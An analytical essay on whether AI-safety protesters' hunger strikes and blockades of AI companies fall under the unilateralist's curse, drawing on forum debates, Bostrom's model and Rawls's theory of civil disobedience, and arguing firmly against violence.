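Before anyone blockaded OpenAI, a commenter in the forum exchange *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action* used such a blockade to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. Most people on a forum about AI risk might conclude that a blockade would do harm, while a small minority might disagree and go ahead. The commenter feared that it would make OpenAI's engineers hostile to safety work, polarise the issue, lead people to picture killer robots instead of the real problem, and make the whole field look crazy.

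How well the model fits depends on the tactic.

| Tactic | Can one person do it? | Do others bear harm that is hard to undo? | Is it unclear whether it helps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful rally | Not really, since it needs a crowd | Very little | Yes, but the effect is probably small |
| Hunger strike | Yes | Possibly, and a death is permanent | Yes |
| Blockade | A few people can | Some, though public anger may fade | Yes |
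| Attack on a person | Yes | Yes | No, it is almost certainly harmful |

The unilateralist objection applies least to a rally, which can't go ahead unless many people decide it is worth attending. The organisers can still be wrong, but they have had to persuade others first, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

The unilateralist objection applies much better to a hunger strike than to a blockade. One person can start a hunger strike, its effect on public opinion is unknown, and its worst outcome, death, is permanent. The blockade of OpenAI's doors needed only a chain and a few people willing to face arrest, but its physical effects ended when the chain came off, and the Grand National protest suggests that any public anger would mostly have faded within six months.

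But early protests may have longer-lasting effects than later ones. The forum commenter thought that direct action against fossil fuel companies was less exposed to the curse, partly because there had already been so much of it that one more protest was unlikely to set the tone. By that reasoning, Stop AI had more reason to consult widely in October 2024, when hardly anyone had protested against AI, than Callender did in November 2026. The commenter added that experts broadly agree that carbon emissions are harmful but disagree about extinction from AI. The commenter also argued that even clumsy climate policies tend to cut emissions somewhat, while a clumsy AI policy might not reduce the danger at all. Both differences make it harder to know whether a given AI protest will help.

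Violence is a special case because there is little honest doubt about its effects. The unilateralist's curse helps explain how it can happen anyway. Suppose a thousand people consider an act with a true value of −3, with the same errors as before. Each has just over a one in a thousand chance of judging it worthwhile, but the probability that at least one of them does is 74 per cent. The numbers are invented and the result depends heavily on errors following a normal curve, but the example shows why a large movement can't rely on nearly all its members having good judgement. It needs a flat prohibition, and anyone who concludes that an attack would do good should take that as a sign that their thinking has gone wrong.

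The model also assumes that people make errors independently, but AI protesters clearly don't. Kirchner and Reichstadter were drawn to the same tactics, and Trazzi went on strike in support of Reichstadter. If everybody made the same error, five people would be no more dangerous than one, and the probability in the example would drop from 0.58 to 0.16. If half the variance in people's errors came from a shared source, such as a book they had all read, the probability would be about 0.41.

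The remedies also work less well when people share the same errors. A commenter under the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90 per cent of people take their opinion from the same guru. A vote would count the guru's opinion many times over, and the other 10 per cent, who reached the opposite view from many different starting points, might well be right. Most people who worry about superintelligence learned about it from a small number of writers. If those writers are wrong about street protest, a poll of their readers is likely to repeat the mistake.

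### What a would-be striker could do

Talking to other people first is the easiest remedy, and two of the September 2025 hunger strikers did so. Reichstadter spoke to Samin before his fast, but Samin was not convinced by his reasons. Another critic told Trazzi in person that a threat to starve wouldn't work. Both men went ahead, since their critics had no power to stop them and each side still thought it was right.

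A would-be striker could also adjust for the number of people who have considered a fast and decided against it. Thousands of people fear extinction from AI, and only a handful have stopped eating. But this is limited evidence against fasting, because most people who don't fast are avoiding hunger and danger, whatever they think of the tactic. In the model, the suffering works like a higher threshold for acting. Someone who thinks a fast would do slightly more good than harm won't go through with one, so the curse is weaker for fasts than for acts that require no personal sacrifice, such as posting a secret online.

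Unfortunately, the prospect of starving may do little to deter someone who is in despair or already wants to die, and this is the volunteer who most needs somebody else's judgement. The healthy and cautious volunteers it does deter probably didn't need deterring.

A vote requires deciding who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues start with the people able to carry out the act, because they are often easy to identify. But this can skew the result, since anyone who thought the act was a bad idea may never have prepared for it. For a hunger strike the skew would be extreme, because a vote among people ready to starve would nearly always approve a fast.

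Samin would give weight to the views of the community that shares the striker's aims, but that community has its own bias. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI safety work has traditionally excluded the public by design and taken place privately among researchers, executives and policymakers. People who chose that approach would probably vote against most kinds of street protest, including lawful marches that seem to have done no harm. Nor can a striker ask everyone superintelligence would affect, since that is everyone on Earth.

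Other campaigners are probably the most useful people to ask, since they would bear most of the damage to the movement's reputation. In September 2025, though, they gave no clear answer. PauseAI distanced itself from the strikes without saying whether they would help, so Trazzi had no verdict from it to defer to. Samin was confident that the wider movement thought the strikes would fail, but he didn't show that it did.

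Even a clear refusal binds only people who accept it. PauseAI refused to let Kirchner and Reichstadter chain OpenAI's doors, and they founded Stop AI, which would. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Reichstadter then left Stop AI in August 2025 and began acting independently. His fast started on 1 September. Each time, a group's decision changed his affiliation, but anyone who shared his cause was still exposed to the consequences of his protests.

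None of Callender's eight conditions for ending his strike gives anyone else in the movement a say. He could have promised to stop if most members of a named group of campaigners asked him to. That would have protected him against misjudgement, and such protection matters more as a strike goes on and hunger affects the striker's thinking. He would have given up little by promising this if he was right that the campaigners supported him.

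### The case for deferring

Campaigners share a reputation. PauseAI had to explain that it wasn't behind the hunger strikes, and later that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had no role in the group. A participant in the 2025 exchange worried that the strikes would lead the public to see AI advocacy as more like Stop AI. A striker who misjudges the public's reaction therefore damages the reputation of other campaigners, who have no way to prevent it.

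An act that looks modest on its own can also prompt others to copy it, and the person who starts it can't control who follows or how far they go. Trazzi's case for the strike rested partly on the hope that others would follow, so if he counts the good they might do, he must also count the harm they might do, including to themselves.

Samin wrote that he would accept some risk of death for a large enough effect, but that most people who think they face that choice are mistaken. He wanted campaigners to presume strongly that anyone who decides to sacrifice their life has miscalculated, especially if a community with the same values disagrees about the consequences. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this presumption would apply even if only one person were able to act, because it is based on how often people have died for a cause without helping it.

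Deferring is also the easier mistake to correct. Someone talked out of a fast in September can start one in October, but nobody can reverse a death or permanent nerve damage. Two weeks of consultation is short compared with even the shortest forecasts of people who say they can't wait because they expect extinction within a few years.

Another participant objected that the rule against gambling with lives applies to other people's lives and mostly not to one's own, noting that medical ethics has long treated researchers who experiment on themselves differently from those who experiment on others. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who would forbid hunger strikes altogether. But a hunger strike can also damage other activists' reputations and encourage frightened strangers to copy it, and self-experiments usually don't have those effects. The right to risk one's own body covers the striker's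 medical risk but not the effects on other people.

### Whether protest decides anything

Protesters can reply that the unilateralist's curse applies to people who impose an outcome, whereas they are only trying to persuade, even if their methods are uncomfortable. A country that releases sulphate particles changes the climate for everybody, but a person fasting outside DeepMind leaves Hassabis, the public and governments free to ignore or ridicule the demand. On this view, if the protest changes policy, it does so by changing other people's minds.

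The reply is sound for rallies and for Trazzi's strike, which lasted a week and asked for one public statement. It is much less convincing for Stop AI's original plan to stop AGI through repeated blockades, because that plan would have imposed an outcome on everyone if it had worked. If Stop AI says instead that its blockades only send a message, it undermines its own necessity defense.

The reply also covers only the effect a protester intends. Hassabis can reject a hunger striker's demand, but if the public decides that everyone who fears superintelligence is unhinged, PauseAI suffers the damage without having a say in it. One person's decision to go on hunger strike affects other activists mostly by changing how outsiders see them.

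### When the minority is right

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives a longer list of people who did well to defy those around them, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who protected Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged his fellow doctors to wash their hands. The post argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of lawsuits and prison, and that another rule in favour of conformity would only slow progress further. Someone who wants to prevent an act should argue that it will cause a specific harm, instead of appealing to a general suspicion of acting alone.

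The advice about specific harms is good, and critics of AI protest have mostly followed it. Samin explained why he expected the strikes to fail, and the forum commenter who raised the unilateralist's curse listed the damage a blockade might do.

These examples support protesters less than they seem to. Tubman and Schindler didn't need to guess how the public would react, because the people they saved were safe whether or not anybody approved. Ellsberg had documents that most citizens had never seen. A hunger striker outside Anthropic has no secret to reveal and rescues nobody directly. The strike's benefit depends entirely on how other people respond, and other campaigners can predict that about as well as the striker can.

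The warning about silencing minorities is a stronger objection to deferring on what to say than to deferring on what to do. People who feared superintelligence were a small minority for many years, and it would have been wrong for them to stop talking just because most experts disagreed. But nobody in the dispute over the strikes asked the strikers to stop talking. A commenter on the post suggests the slogan "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Trazzi could have kept telling everyone that DeepMind should halt, and that campaigners were too timid, without refusing food.

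Protest doesn't divide quite so neatly into thinking and acting, because some opinions get no hearing until somebody does something dramatic. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who thought that the people who control the main media give defenders of unpopular views little space, and that illegal methods get wide attention because they make news. Stop AI's emailed press release, which brought one news outlet to City Hall, is a fair illustration. The need for attention is a reason to do something striking, but it doesn't favour a decision by one person over a decision by 50, and a group that plans a dramatic protest together is likely to get more coverage than somebody who acts alone.

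### Whether the effects are too small to matter

Most protests don't measurably change public opinion, and the AI protests have been small. The objection that one hunger striker makes a decision for the whole movement may therefore be exaggerated. If a week outside DeepMind hardly affected what anyone thought, the striker's decision had little effect on the rest of the movement.

If one person's fast has little effect, the objection is less serious, but most of the reason to fast is gone too. A striker who thinks a fast is too minor to hurt the cause but still worth the hunger has to explain why it would do more good than harm. The striker might expect it to influence a few people who matter, such as DeepMind's employees, while any bad impression on the wider public is slight and soon forgotten. Or the striker might think that any attention helps a cause few people have heard of. Trazzi's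 conversations with sympathetic staff fit the first explanation, although nothing is known to have come of them.

Protests that usually have no effect can occasionally have a large one. Stop AI's blockades attracted modest coverage, but the disappearance of one of its founders made national news. Armstrong's warning about small chances of disaster applies here, because the average effect of past protests, most of which nobody noticed, is a poor guide to what would happen if a hunger striker died outside Anthropic.

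### The companies as unilateralists

Some protesters apply the objection to the AI companies instead. At the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger said that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads" and that the public was expected to lie down and take it, according to Gazetteer SF. Krueger spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and believes that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*.

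The model fits the companies better than it fits the protesters. A few firms are each able to build superintelligence, only one has to do it for everybody to be harmed, and extinction is irreversible. In 2016 Armstrong described future AI as combining all three of his danger signs, and said that large technology companies should take the curse into account before releasing something that regulators could not easily withdraw. If the five companies that non-profits sued in November 2026 were the five people in the example, the chance that at least one would go ahead with a harmful project would be 0.58.

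The figure could be higher than 0.58, because the model assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. Companies also want revenue, and their staff want to believe in their work. If these motives raised each company's estimate by half a unit, the figure would rise to 0.84.

A company can argue that it must build the technology before a less careful rival does. Bostrom and colleagues give an example of how this reasoning can go wrong. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and decided to tell nobody. After war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he spoke to colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

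The companies might also say that their work isn't unilateral, since the law permits it and millions of people choose to use their products. But there is no law yet on whether anyone may build superintelligence, so obeying the law doesn't remove the unilateralist bias. A hypothetical vote would also go against the companies, at least in the United States, where 77 per cent of Americans in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll wanted them either to slow down or to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful AI.

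So Krueger's charge is largely right. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks protesters should leave the matter to the companies, and it means that a risky unilateral act continues even if no one protests. But it is a poor answer to Samin, who also opposes the companies and thinks the strikes won't stop them. The protesters and the companies can both be acting on the most optimistic estimate in their group.

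The charge also commits protesters to a standard they may not meet themselves. Someone who says the companies should bow to public opinion has to consider what the public would think of a blockade. Nobody has polled Americans on Stop AI, but most Britons disliked Just Stop Oil. A protester could answer that the majority has a stronger claim to decide whether its survival is put at risk than to decide whether somebody may sit in a doorway. That answer has some merit, but it defends a sit-in better than it defends tactics that make that majority harder to persuade.

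The usual remedy for the unilateralist's curse is fragile for the companies. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block something that needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic member then decides. The conditional pause that Trazzi asked for needs such agreement, since DeepMind would halt only if all the other major companies did. If each firm judges the pause for itself, one refusal is enough to keep all of them racing, even if most would rather stop. This is a strong reason to ask governments to impose a pause, as Samin suggested.

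### How much dissent at once

The unilateralist's curse is about people who misjudge an act. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls identified a problem that would remain even if every protester judged correctly. The excerpt *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience* lists three conditions that civil disobedience in a nearly just democracy normally has to meet. It should oppose a substantial and clear injustice, ordinary political appeals should already have failed, and groups with equally good cases should, if necessary, coordinate how much of it they do.

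The need for coordination comes from fairness. If one group's grievance entitles it to break the law, any other group with a similar grievance has the same right. If they all use it at once, respect for the law may break down, and the public may stop listening to any of them. Rawls briefly considers a rota or a lottery but dismisses both as completely unrealistic. He prefers "a cooperative political alliance of the minorities", in which each group has a chance to protest and the total amount of protest stays within limits.

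Rawls thought that this situation would be unusual, but he added that every injured group is tempted to think its own claim as strong as any other group's. He concluded that it is often wise to presume that all the claims are equally good, even if they aren't. People who fear extinction may think their claim stronger than any other, because no other cause seems comparably large. Campaigners against data centres, job losses and military uses of AI are unlikely to accept that they should wait.

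AI protests are far too small to threaten respect for the constitution. Blockades have involved dozens of people and lawful marches hundreds. Rawls's worry about the public's attention is more realistic, because reporters give AI protests limited space and often cover several grievances in one story. On the day of Anthropic's share sale, people who feared superintelligence protested alongside people who feared a financial bubble.

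Some of the groups have started to form something like the alliance that Rawls described. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports on a march past AI companies' offices in London in early 2026, where Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they came from different organisations and did not agree on everything, but had all reached the same conclusion, which was to slow down. A similar coalition marched in San Francisco that March. Trazzi listed PauseAI, QuitGPT, Krueger and Nate Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, among those taking part. But both alliances were for lawful marches. The groups have no known agreement limiting blockades or hunger strikes, and the people who would stage them are the least likely to join one.

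Rawls would probably have rejected the blockades even without considering coordination. He wanted civil disobedience to concentrate on violations of basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote, because everyone can see them. He thought economic policy was usually a bad target, since people's views of it depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs" about which reasonable citizens disagree. The dispute over whether superintelligence would kill everyone also depends on such beliefs.

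Later philosophers have attacked each of Rawls's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes a dispute over anti-nuclear protest that is close to the case of AI. Ronald Dworkin thought such protest unjustified because it depended on judgements about policy. Robert Goodin answered that the line between policy and justice is flimsy and that people may disobey for the sake of the common good. Goodin has the better case here, because it would be strange to exclude protest against a risk to everyone's life from civil disobedience just because experts dispute the size of the risk. Rawls's focus on laws and government policies also leaves protests against private bodies such as banks and laboratories in doubt, but other critics have defended them.

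The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that protest groups may have no time to coordinate and that other groups may refuse. A group with a good case should not lose the right to protest because others won't cooperate. This argument is persuasive for groups that have tried to coordinate. Stop AI announced its first sit-in ahead of time and could have sought other campaigners' views, so lack of time is a weak excuse for the blockades. Reichstadter and Trazzi had at least heard objections before they fasted.

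Rawls gives another reason to defer, which doesn't depend on who is more likely to be right. He says people who join together for a political purpose take on obligations to one another, and these can limit what each of them may do. A member of PauseAI who secretly planned a blockade would break those obligations even if the blockade worked. Someone who has openly left the group owes it much less, which counts in favour of Kirchner's and Reichstadter's decision to found their own. But that decision doesn't help campaigners who never had any tie to the two founders and still have to answer for their actions.

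Minorities can also claim a right to keep objecting after they have lost the argument. The philosopher David Lefkowitz accepts that democracies must at some point stop debating and decide. But he argues that because a minority might have won with more time or money, its right to take part in politics should include suitably restrained civil disobedience afterwards. Joseph Raz, who rejects such a right in liberal states, points out that it would belong to one's opponents as well, whether or not their cause is correct. If the fear of extinction entitles Stop AI to chain OpenAI's doors, then someone who believes that AI will cure their child's disease may chain PauseAI's doors.
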